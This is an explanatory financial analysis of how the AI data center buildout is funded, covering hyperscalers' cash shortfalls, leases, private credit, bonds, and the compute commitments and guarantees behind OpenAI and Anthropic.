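The simplest omission is the finance lease, a lease so close to a purchase that the tenant records the equipment or building as its own asset. The tenant pays over several years, so the full price does not appear as capital expenditure in the cash flow statement. According to 王's figures, Microsoft's capital expenditure for the third quarter was 39.4 billion dollars in cash, but 45.2 billion with finance leases. Including the leases would have reduced its surplus by nearly 6 billion dollars.

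Data center construction by separate vehicles is harder to see. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a short analysis from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), explains that a technology company that leases a data center from such a vehicle replaces a large upfront payment with years of operating expenses. Its capital expenditure is lower during construction, and its operating cash flow is lower once it starts paying rent.

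If Meta had itself paid the 30 billion dollars for Hyperion, in equal parts over four years, its capital expenditure would have been almost 2 billion higher each quarter. That would have nearly doubled its deficit in the third quarter of 2026. The March draft cites an estimate from the rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers together have lease commitments of about 970 billion dollars, most of them not yet on their balance sheets.

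These omissions help explain an apparent mismatch between the outside funding forecast in the paper and the companies' cash shortfall. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley that hyperscalers' extra computing capacity will cost roughly 2.9 trillion dollars from 2025 to 2028, with more than half, or an average of at least 360 billion a year, coming from outside investors. Yet the five companies had a surplus in the first nine months of 2025 and needed only 64.6 billion, before debt repayments, in the same months of 2026. If Morgan Stanley is right, either most of the outside money goes to buildings that are never counted in the companies' capital expenditure, or the shortfall must grow very quickly. Comparing spending with cash flow gives good evidence that the companies are reaching the limits of their income, but it is a poor measure of how much outside finance the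 buildout uses.

These totals include spending abroad and on things other than AI. That is less of a problem here than in estimating the size of the buildout, because the companies have to pay for that spending out of the same cash flow.

### The move from cash flow to debt

The BIS described the change in January, before the combined shortfall appeared. Technology companies had long carried much less debt than other American firms because their profits paid for their investments. *Financing the AI boom* found that free cash flow at the same five companies had recently fallen below capital expenditure. This happens before the shortfall Van Nieuwerburgh describes. Free cash flow is what remains of operating cash flow after capital expenditure, so it falls below capital expenditure once that spending takes more than half of operating cash flow.

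Some of the new borrowing has been ordinary. In its March analysis, BIS called corporate bonds the hyperscalers' main source of financing and put their gross issuance in 2025 at more than $100 billion. Most of the bonds had maturities of over five years. A single Microsoft sale in October 2026 equaled about a quarter of the 2025 total.

For private credit, the January study gives these figures:

- Outstanding loans from private credit funds to AI-related companies have grown from almost nothing to over 200 billion dollars.
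- Their share of all private credit lending has risen from less than 1 percent to almost 8 percent.
- Funds made more than 40 billion dollars of such loans in 2025, compared with about 3 billion in 2010.
- By 2030, the outstanding amount could reach about 300 to 600 billion dollars.

For these numbers, the researchers counted borrowers that a commercial database classes under AI, big data or cloud technology. The average loan was $169 million, and Hyperion's $27 billion debt is about 160 times as large. The figures are better read as evidence that private lenders have become comfortable with AI companies in general, not as a measure of how the five hyperscalers fill their funding gap.

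The forecast for 2030 may also be too low if Van Nieuwerburgh is right about the size of the buildout. The BIS researchers based it on projections that American data center investment will reach 0.8 to 1.3 percent of GDP in five years, while Van Nieuwerburgh expects an average of 3.63 percent. He reports that Morgan Stanley already expects private credit to supply about $800 billion by 2028.

One BIS judgment has held up less well, because companies now seem willing to sell shares as well as borrow. The January study argued that selling new shares might be neither timely nor cheap, since AI valuations were volatile and new shares dilute existing owners' stakes. Alphabet raised about 12.4 billion dollars from share sales in 2026, and Phillips reports that Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. Debt remains the larger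 source. Alphabet raised 29 billion dollars from debt, more than twice as much as from shares.

### Forecasts for 2027

The companies expect to spend more in 2027, though few have said how much. Amazon told investors that its capital expenditure would rise significantly. Meta said only that it would "continue investing aggressively". Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five hyperscalers will spend 1.09 trillion dollars that year, while 王 cites an industry expectation of 1.3 trillion for the largest companies.

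Whether the gap widens depends as much on operating cash flow as on spending. Annualizing the nine-month operating cash flow gives about 724 billion dollars for 2026, which is probably a little low because it leaves out the holiday quarter. The table shows the narrow gap in 2027 if operating cash flow grows from that level by 29 percent, the five companies' rate over the first nine months of 2026, or by 10 percent, the rate for the four largest in the third quarter.

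| Capital expenditure in 2027 | Gap if cash flow grows 29% | Gap if cash flow grows 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $1.09 trillion | about $160 billion | about $290 billion |
| $1.3 trillion | about $370 billion | about $500 billion |

All four results are many times the 14 billion dollar gap of the first nine months of 2026, and none includes dividends or debt repayments. Even on the lower spending estimate, the companies' operating cash flow would have to grow by about 50 percent to avoid a gap. Gaps this large greatly weaken the argument that the companies could manage by drawing on savings. Meta's 82 billion dollars would be a small part of what the group needed.

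According to 王, the rating agency S&P Global also expects the shortfall to last, with negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for the five hyperscalers and SpaceX as a group and no recovery until 2029. Companies pay for a data center before they can sell its capacity, so a few years of negative cash flow would not prove that the investment was a mistake. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39 percent in a year, Microsoft's Azure 48 percent and Google Cloud 103 percent.

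The companies also have customers under contract. Bao reports that Amazon's cloud business has a backlog of 578 billion dollars, and Ehsan puts Microsoft's contracted commercial revenue at 677 billion. The payments are due over several years and must also cover running costs, so these totals cannot be compared directly with capital expenditure. The revenue also depends on the customers' ability to pay. OpenAI, one of the customers that recently signed new agreements with Amazon, has to raise much of the money it spends on computing.

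## How OpenAI and Anthropic pay for computing capacity

AI labs have enormous computing bills and short financial histories. They therefore rely on the hyperscalers' credit, as Van Nieuwerburgh argued in March.

A lab that leases its computing capacity needs to own very little. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, which is less than Amazon's capital expenditure in a single day. By the end of June, Anthropic had also signed $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

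### Revenue and losses

Anthropic plans to list its shares on the stock market, so it has to publish its accounts. It added third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November. OpenAI has no public filing, and its figures come from press reports of what it told investors.

| July–September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
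| Growth from the previous quarter | nearly 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| Adjusted result as a share of revenue | −109% | +15% |

The OpenAI figures come from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* and 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Both companies' adjusted results exclude stock pay, and Anthropic's also exclude the cost of matching employees' charitable donations. Including OpenAI's $2.6 billion in stock pay would bring its loss to at least $13.5 billion.

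With those costs included, Anthropic had an operating loss of 567 million dollars, after a profit of 974 million the quarter before. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it bought 5 billion dollars of computing at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic also reported a net loss of 23.3 billion dollars. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) attributes most of that to an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debts that can turn into shares. The notes rose in value with the company, and the charge used no cash.

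Anthropic's revenue covered its running costs, apart from stock pay and donations, while OpenAI's covered a little under half. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. That fell to 55 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, because revenue grew much faster than the cost of capacity it had ordered in advance.

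OpenAI's losses are also shrinking relative to its revenue, from about $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. But its forecasts have been unreliable. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

### One dollar from an investor to a bondholder

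The Lake Mariner data center in New York State is an example of how an investor's money passes through a lab to the people who financed a building. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the contracts in its case study *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

1. **Investor to lab.** GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, was one of the lead investors in Anthropic's funding round in May. Suppose it pays one dollar for new shares.
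2. **Lab to cloud company.** Anthropic pays the dollar to Fluidstack, which supplies it with data center capacity and helps run the equipment.
3. **Cloud company to landlord.** Fluidstack pays rent to a project company set up by TeraWulf, the developer of the site.
4. **Landlord to bondholder.** The project company pays interest of 7.75 percent to the investors who lent it 3.2 billion dollars for construction.

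Only part of the dollar reaches the bondholders, because each company along the way spends some of it on its own costs. The dollar could come from a customer instead of GIC, but a lab that loses money also needs investors. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 1 June that institutions had invested more than 90 billion dollars in Anthropic since the start of the year.

If an AI lab rents computing capacity from a hyperscaler, its payment becomes part of the hyperscaler's operating cash flow. So the cash flow that Van Nieuwerburgh compares with capital expenditure already includes outside money that investors gave the labs.

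Comparing a hyperscaler's capital expenditure with its operating cash flow is even less reliable when the hyperscaler invests in its own customer. Suppose Amazon invests a dollar in Anthropic, which spends it on Amazon's cloud service. Amazon records the stake as a financial investment, so buying it doesn't add to capital expenditure or reduce operating cash flow. Anthropic's cloud payment does raise operating cash flow, so Amazon's funding gap can look up to a dollar smaller even though Amazon has only received its own money back.

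OpenAI's adjusted loss of 10.9 billion dollars gives a rough ceiling on how much of its investors' money reaches Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Those four companies had combined operating cash flow of about 175 billion dollars in the third quarter, so even the full 10.9 billion would be only about 6 percent of the total. The true share is probably lower, because OpenAI also pays staff and other suppliers. Even so, the labs' fundraising could have a large effect on the four companies' combined shortfall after capital expenditure, which was about 25 billion dollars and would have been about 36 billion without the 10.9 billion.

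### Suppliers that are also investors

Several companies sell computing capacity or chips to the labs and also give them money.

| Company | Money invested in or promised to a lab | What the lab has agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic: about $13 billion, and up to $20 billion more | At least $110 billion of cloud services |
| Amazon | OpenAI: $50 billion | About $138 billion of cloud services |
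| Google | Anthropic: funding that includes $30 billion it can tie to revenue targets | At least $121 billion of cloud services |
| Broadcom | Anthropic: up to $42 billion of credit | Leases of AI chips |

The table's figures for Amazon's investments come from Fortune (2026) and Enki AI's *AI Compute Financing, $35 B Apollo Deal for Anthropic, 3.5 GW Target*. Those for Anthropic's cloud commitments come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The figure for OpenAI's contract with Amazon is less certain because it is a total for both labs minus Anthropic's 110 billion dollars. That total comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), in the newsletter AIStockWire, which counts signed contracts at their maximum value.

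Amazon's investments in Anthropic and OpenAI could cover at most 30 percent of what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon and 36 percent of what OpenAI has committed. The labs will have to get the rest from customers, lenders and other investors. The deals are therefore only partly circular, although Amazon's investments do help the labs buy more from it.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Anthropic can pay its quarterly rent for Broadcom's AI chips with notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. The interest is 9 percent a year, and Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter. A billion dollars of rent postponed for four years would become a debt of about $1.43 billion. This lets Anthropic use the chips before it has earned the money to pay for them, but leaves Broadcom with a claim on a young company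 instead of cash.

Google has the right to tie 30 billion dollars of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, it could lose access to some of this money just when it needed it.

OpenAI and Anthropic matter more to the hyperscalers' future income than to their present cash flow. AIStockWire counts $248 billion in contracts between the two labs and Amazon, equal to about 43 percent of Amazon's cloud backlog. It counts about $300 billion with Microsoft, equal to about 44 percent of Microsoft's contracted commercial revenue. The comparison is imperfect because AIStockWire includes optional amounts that a company may leave out of its backlog. Even so, large backlogs are weaker evidence of broad demand for AI if two customers account for so much of them.

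Outsiders have trouble tracing these connections. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 securities filings and found eighteen business relationships. Anthropic and the partner named each other in only four of them. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differed by $15.7 billion.

### When the bills fall due

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is more than thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, but the payments continue until 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months to September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030.

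The table assumes that the 447.5 billion includes the first year's payments. Its last column shows the revenue Anthropic would need for these commitments to equal 55 percent of revenue, the share that went to computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

| Period | Commitments due | Average per year | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026–September 2027 | $70 billion | $70 billion | about $127 billion |
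| October 2027–December 2030 | $378 billion | $116 billion | about $211 billion |
| 2031–2045 | $448 billion | $30 billion | about $54 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about 68 billion dollars a year. To earn 127 billion over the following twelve months, it would have to increase revenue by about 27 percent each quarter. Revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, so this is plausible even if growth keeps slowing. To reach the average for the second period, revenue would have to rise by a little under 50 percent a year from its third-quarter level. The average presumably falls after 2030 because Anthropic has not yet ordered most of the capacity it will use then.

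These growth rates could be too high, because about $213.8 billion of the commitments are in contracts that include termination rights or depend on conditions not yet met. Agreements with Elon Musk's SpaceX may account for much of this. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) values them at up to $120.5 billion, and either side could cancel the first of them with 90 days' notice. The growth rates could also be too low, because Anthropic expects to pay another $150 to $175 billion under contracts that set no fixed amount, and it will probably sign more contracts.

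Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are stricter. Anthropic must pay them at least 276.2 billion dollars whether or not it uses the capacity, though only as they deliver it. AIStockWire notes that Anthropic can end a contract if the supplier seriously breaks it.

Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitment. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, point out that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about 10.8 billion dollars of future purchases, which would cover less than two months of the payments Anthropic owes over the next year. So far, this flexibility has helped Anthropic. It reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

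Ordering too little capacity is also expensive, as the third quarter's short-term purchases show. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that it is better to lose customers for a while than to bankrupt the company by overestimating demand (Tech Brew, 2026).

OpenAI has not published a payment schedule. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Most of the contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race*, reports that OpenAI expects to spend roughly $750 billion on computing through 2030. If that covers the five years from 2026, it averages $150 billion a year, or three times the annualized revenue OpenAI reported in October.

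Based on its second and third quarters, OpenAI's revenue for 2026 would be about 35 billion dollars. It would then have to grow by more than 75 percent a year for the five-year total to match the computing bill, with nothing left for wages or other costs. OpenAI therefore needs faster growth than Anthropic, starting from lower revenue and while still losing money, or it needs investors to keep paying part of the bill. It could also build less, since its spending forecast is not binding.

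### Guarantees from stronger companies

Some investors will lend against a lab's promises to pay only if a financially stronger company agrees to cover any payments the lab misses. The stronger company provides little or no money at the start but takes on a contingent obligation. This obligation is like Millbrook's residual value guarantee, except that it covers another company's debts.

Google provides this support at Lake Mariner. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google can either pay the missing rent and take over the lease or make a termination payment toward the project's debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf. It also benefits because Anthropic uses Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs).

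Google's promise takes effect only when the lease on each building begins, so until then lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish construction. The interest rate of 7.75 percent, more than a percentage point above the rate on the Hyperion bonds, suggests that lenders still see considerable risk. TeraWulf also has a 401-megawatt lease with Anthropic in Kentucky, but support agreements differ between projects, so Lake Mariner's terms may not apply there.

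Broadcom supports a much larger deal for the chips themselves. Investors led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo have committed $34.5 billion to a special-purpose vehicle that buys TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The vehicle's debt has three tranches, or layers, that differ in order of repayment.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
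| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. Investors in A1 and A2 receive the proceeds first, and Broadcom covers any shortfall, up to a reported $29 billion. The B investors receive only what is left after A1 and A2 are repaid.

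The difference of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, because A2 investors also get their money back before B investors do.

These deals strongly support Van Nieuwerburgh's point that labs depend on other companies' credit, although Broadcom is a chip maker, not one of his five hyperscalers. The B tranche is a partial exception, because its investors lent 4.5 billion dollars with only Anthropic's payments and the equipment to rely on. But it is 13 percent of the deal, and borrowing this way cost Anthropic considerably more.

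A guarantee also increases what the guarantor could lose if one company fails. Google owns part of Anthropic, sells it cloud services and guarantees rent on buildings Anthropic uses. If Anthropic ran out of money, Google's investment would lose value, its expected sales would fall and it could have to pay on the guarantees, all at about the same time.

### Whether the labs could run short of money in 2027

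The most specific warning about OpenAI is for 2028, when the company itself expected to use up $85 billion of cash, according to Claw Times, relaying Wall Street Journal reporting from the spring. OpenAI did not expect to break even until after 2030. S&P Global's forecast for 2027 concerns the hyperscalers and SpaceX, and Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft does not predict that the labs will run out of money in any year.

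Epoch AI argued in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing capacity. Its main example was the 50 billion dollar construction program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below 9 billion. Investors have since provided or committed almost 50 billion dollars of debt: the 34.5 billion for chips and about 15.2 billion for five data centers. They agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Epoch AI reasons that if investors would lend that much against a small lab's promises, they should lend more to OpenAI and Anthropic now that both are much larger.

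The case study is good evidence that lenders were willing to finance Anthropic in early 2026. It is weaker evidence that they can finance everything the labs have planned since then, because the debt equals less than 6 percent of Anthropic's current commitments. The lenders took a risk on Anthropic, and its annualized revenue then rose to more than 47 billion dollars by May. Lenders might be more cautious about a lab that grew more slowly.

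Guarantees could run out before loans do. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to extend the chip deal to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. The first deal required Broadcom to support $30 billion of debt for a little over one gigawatt. On the same terms, 20 gigawatts would require it to support up to about $600 billion. Broadcom's exposure falls as the labs pay rent, so it would never face the whole sum at once, but it would probably have to share the risk with other companies or leave more of it to investors.

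The Information took the opposite view in May. Its article about a discussion with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda described capital as the main bottleneck. These companies rent out AI computing capacity and must raise a lot of money to do so. The two views can both be true if money is plentiful for projects with a strong guarantor and scarce for the rest.

Anthropic looks unlikely to run short of money in 2027. At the end of September, it had 146.6 billion dollars in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the commitments due over the following year. Its revenue already covered most of its costs.

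OpenAI depends more on its investors. Amazon, the chip maker Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed in early 2026 to provide it with $110 billion, according to Enki AI. Subtracting its adjusted losses for the second and third quarters would leave about $89 billion, enough to cover two more years of losses at the third-quarter rate. This is a crude estimate, because an operating loss differs from cash spent, the investors may not pay everything at once, and OpenAI had other savings. The money would last through 2027 if losses stayed level, but not if they grew quickly as new computing contracts began.

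## Bonds and leases backed by the technology companies

A hyperscaler can back a data center with its own credit by borrowing the money itself, usually with bonds, or by signing a long lease that a developer can borrow against. Leases matter more to Van Nieuwerburgh's claim about hidden risk because they can take years to appear in the company's accounts, while bonds appear immediately.

### How the bonds work

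A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can buy and resell. The company receives the money at the start, pays interest at a fixed rate (the coupon), and repays the original sum on the maturity date. Hyperscalers mostly sell senior unsecured bonds, whose holders have a claim on the whole company rather than on a particular building.

Investors compare a bond's yield with that of a US Treasury bond of the same length, because the government is very unlikely to default, and call the difference the spread. When Microsoft sold ten-year bonds on 29 October 2026, it paid 5.55 percent, of which the spread was only 0.65 percentage points. Most of a strong company's interest cost therefore depends on the market for government debt rather than on lenders' opinion of the company.

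A large sale usually includes bonds with several maturities. Microsoft's ran from two to 40 years, according to Azhar's *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (2026). Meta's first euro bonds ran from four to 38 years, according to Business Standard's *Meta kicks off first euro bond sale* (2026). Microsoft's 40-year bonds will outlast many generations of AI chips, but their holders depend on Microsoft's ability to pay in 2066 rather than on the chips.

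### How much the companies have borrowed

The five hyperscalers had sold $182 billion of bonds in the United States in 2026 by 30 October, according to *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026). Meta and Oracle added about $25 billion in the first days of November. The five companies sold $93.3 billion in 2025 and less than $17 billion in 2024.

The table lists each company's largest dollar bond sales. Moody's (2026) gave the ratings in February in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*.

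| Company | Moody's rating, February 2026 | Largest dollar bond sales in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Aaa (the highest) | $25 billion |
| Alphabet | Aa2 | $25 billion |
| Meta | Aa3 | $25 billion and $15 billion |
| Amazon | A1 | $37 billion and $25 billion |
| Oracle | Baa2 | $25 billion and about $10 billion |

The companies have also borrowed in euros. Amazon raised 14.5 billion euros in March, in the same week as its $37 billion sale. Meta raised 9 billion euros in November, and 金融界 reported that Alphabet planned to raise 6 billion euros in its second euro sale of the year.

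Bonds have already played a larger part than Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft suggested. He cited Morgan Stanley's forecast that corporate debt would supply about $200 billion for the hyperscalers' extra computing capacity from 2025 to 2028, against about $800 billion from private credit. The five companies have already issued about $300 billion of dollar bonds in 2025 and 2026. The comparison is rough because some of that money will repay old debts or pay for other things, but it suggests that the largest companies are raising much of their outside money openly, in their own names.

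Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* supports this view. It estimates that investors hold about $520 billion of the hyperscalers' senior unsecured bonds, roughly twice the amount of project and data center loans. Bond funds, insurers and pension funds are among the main holders. The $520 billion presumably includes debt issued before the AI boom.

### What investors charge

Lenders charge some of the five companies much more than others. Microsoft's 30-year bonds had a spread of 0.95 percentage points. Less than a week later, Meta paid a spread of 2.2 points on bonds of about the same length, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026). On a billion dollars of debt, the difference is $12.5 million a year. Ehsan (2026), in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*, found a similar gap in Europe.

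Meta's spread was also almost 0.9 points higher than in April. Orders had fallen from $96 billion to $58 billion, but Meta was selling fewer bonds, and orders were nearly four times the amount on offer in both sales. Meta could still find plenty of buyers as long as it paid them more. Its euro sale attracted 53 billion euros of orders, a European record for a company. 东方财富网's *Meta首次进军欧元债券市场 530亿欧元认购需求创历史纪录* (2026) notes that Meta offered a clearly higher premium than its peers.

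The extra cost is small for a company of Meta's size. An additional 0.9 percentage points on the whole $15 billion would add $135 million a year in interest, while Meta's operating cash flow was $32.8 billion in the third quarter. Spreads would have to rise much further before interest costs alone gave Meta a strong reason to build less.

Oracle is in a weaker position. Its November bonds had coupons of 7 to 8.65 percent. In February, Moody's had a negative outlook on Oracle's rating, meaning that a downgrade was more likely than usual. A two-step downgrade would put Oracle below investment grade. CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits* reported that Standard & Poor's also had a negative outlook, while Fitch's was stable. Moody's had a positive outlook on Amazon, and in August it reaffirmed Microsoft's top rating.

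Credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, show a similar ranking. Insuring $10 million of debt for a year cost about $116,000 for Meta and $275,000 for Oracle in late October, based on InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. These prices overstate expected losses because they include a profit for the seller, but they still suggest that investors consider Oracle much riskier than Meta.

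### Selling new shares

A company can limit its debt by selling new shares, though this dilutes existing shareholders' stakes. Oracle raised $20 billion on 2 November by selling bonds and shares, with about half coming from the shares. It sold 86.2 million shares at $116 each, 11.2 percent below the previous closing price (EconoTimes, *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes*, 2026). The sale increased the number of Oracle shares by about 3 percent. Oracle had also sold mandatory convertible preferred stock in February. Such shares usually pay a fixed dividend and must later convert into ordinary shares, so rating agencies tend to treat them partly as equity.

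The November sale didn't match Oracle's earlier guidance. In February, Oracle said it planned to raise up to $50 billion and did not expect to issue more bonds in 2026. At the end of its financial year, it said again that it did not expect more debt that calendar year. According to Ehsan (2026), in *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*, Oracle made a new promise in late October to cap its fundraising through 2030 and reached the cap within days. Its shares fell sharply. Investors therefore have good reason to doubt a company's assurances about how much it will borrow while its construction plans keep growing.

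Customers can reduce the amount a company needs to raise by prepaying or by supplying hardware themselves. Oracle put the portion of its large AI contracts covered in these ways at $75 billion. For that portion, the customer has to find the money before Oracle can build.

Alphabet, which has the larger share plan, announced in June that it would issue more than $80 billion of shares to pay for AI, according to 许's article *美AI巨头发债2440亿较去年翻倍，债市喊撑不住了*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. This did little to reassure bond investors, who took it as a sign that Alphabet would spend more, not that it would borrow less.

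### Whether AI borrowing raises interest rates for others

Heavy borrowing by technology companies could make credit more expensive for other borrowers. Bond funds that already hold a lot of corporate debt may want higher spreads before they buy more from any company. The buildout also adds to the demand for savings, which could push up Treasury yields and therefore rates on mortgages and most other loans.

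The amounts are large enough to make this plausible. Companies, governments and financial institutions had sold a record $6.61 trillion of bonds worldwide by late October, 15 percent more than a year earlier. Cloud companies and data center developers sold nearly $368 billion of that, more than six times as much as in the same period of 2025. 金融界 reports that they contributed about a third of the overall increase, twice as much as governments did. But their bonds were still less than 6 percent of the total.

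In July, investors struggled to absorb $75 billion of bonds that Nvidia, SpaceX and Amazon had sold within a few weeks. Over one week, the spread on Alphabet's ten-year bonds rose by 0.12 percentage points and on Meta's by 0.16, while the average for all investment-grade bonds rose by only 0.02. A company borrowing $1 billion would pay $200,000 more a year if its spread rose by 0.02 points. Some of the rise in the average probably came from the technology companies, because it includes their bonds.

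Other companies could still find buyers for their bonds in the autumn. On the day Oracle sold its bonds, 16 other companies borrowed in the US investment-grade market, making it the busiest day by number of borrowers since September. This is good evidence that the hyperscalers had not shut others out of that market, but it is little evidence about companies with poor ratings. Chicago Booth reports that fears of AI debt crowding out other borrowers have lowered valuations, though such fears can affect prices even if they are mistaken.

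The pressure could increase, as Bloomberg's research arm estimates that a group of hyperscalers and smaller AI cloud companies will invest nearly $4.5 trillion over three years, according to 金融界. 许 reports that Travis King of Voya Investment Management said investors were already holding back to leave room for the next deal. Fund managers also find these bonds harder to avoid because the bonds make up a growing share of the indexes that managers are measured against.

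So far, heavy borrowing seems to have raised the technology companies' own costs much more than other companies' spreads. Its effect on Treasury yields is harder to judge. Microsoft's terms imply yields of about 4.9 percent on ten-year Treasury bonds and 5.3 percent on 30-year bonds, but budget deficits, inflation and central bank policy all influence those rates. Comparing corporate spreads would not reveal an increase that affects every borrower equally.

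### Why a long lease resembles debt

Much like a borrower, a tenant with a long lease owes fixed payments for years, usually even if it no longer needs the building. Moody's therefore counts leases as debt and rent as interest when it assesses a company.

US accounting rules require tenants to record most leases as liabilities, but only once the lease begins. According to MY-CPE, a training company for accountants, when a tenant gains control of the building, it records a liability for the value of the rent it still owes and an asset for its right to use the building. Leases of a year or less are exempt.

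The tenant normally owes no rent until the landlord delivers the building, and construction may run late or fail. Accountants therefore treat the signed lease somewhat like an order for goods that have not arrived. This is reasonable for one office, but a hyperscaler may sign leases for dozens of data centers two or three years before they open. The company discloses the total in the notes to its accounts, outside its reported liabilities.

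### A ten-year lease in the accounts

Suppose Millbrook Hosting, the imaginary company with $100 million of assets and $20 million of debt, signs a ten-year lease on a hall that will open in two years. The rent is $5 million, due at the end of each year.

Rent due in ten years is worth less than rent due today, so accountants discount the later payments. They use the interest rate built into the lease or, if the tenant cannot work that out, roughly the rate it would pay on a secured loan. With a yearly rent of R, an interest rate of r and n years left, the liability is:

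R × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

At an interest rate of 6 percent, Millbrook's accounts would develop like this:

| Date | Rent still to pay | Liability on the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | $50 million | None |
| Opening day, two years later | $50 million | $36.8 million |
| One year after opening | $45 million | $34.0 million |
| Five years after opening | $25 million | $21.1 million |
| Ten years after opening | None | None |

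If nothing else changes, Millbrook's reported leverage stays at 20 percent for two years and then rises to about 42 percent on opening day. Millbrook made the commitment when it signed, so a lender who looked only at the balance sheet would learn of it two years after the fact.

Renewal options can keep the liability low even after the hall opens. Suppose Millbrook signs for four years, with the right to extend to ten. It must count the later years only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's interprets as a probability above 70 percent. If Millbrook thinks the chance of renewal is 60 percent, it records a liability of $17.3 million instead of $36.8 million, although it will probably pay rent for all ten years.

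Moody's expects this to matter more for AI data centers than for older ones. American data center leases used to last 10 to 15 years, but tenants now want shorter terms that match the equipment's useful life of four to six years. Renewing means buying a new generation of chips, so a company can truthfully say it doesn't yet know whether it will renew. Landlords who accept short leases often want a residual value guarantee in return, as at Hyperion.

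### How much rent the companies have promised

Moody's calculated from the five hyperscalers' accounts that they had promised $969 billion of future rent at the end of 2025, including $662 billion for leases that had not begun. A year earlier, the figure for leases not yet begun was $231 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh rounds the 2025 totals to $970 billion and $660 billion in his March draft. S&P Global made a similar count of about $675 billion, according to Chicago Booth.

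The $662 billion equals 113 percent of the companies' debt as Moody's measures it, but the total is undiscounted, so the leases will add less than that to their debt when they begin. If every lease lasted 15 years and the interest rate were 6 percent, the liability would be about $430 billion, or a little over 70 percent of existing debt. The total could also understate the eventual payments, because it omits renewal periods the companies are not reasonably certain to use.

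By August, Morgan Stanley estimated that the hyperscalers had $1.1 trillion in leases that had not yet begun, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). That is about two-thirds more than Moody's found for the end of 2025, though the two firms may count somewhat differently.

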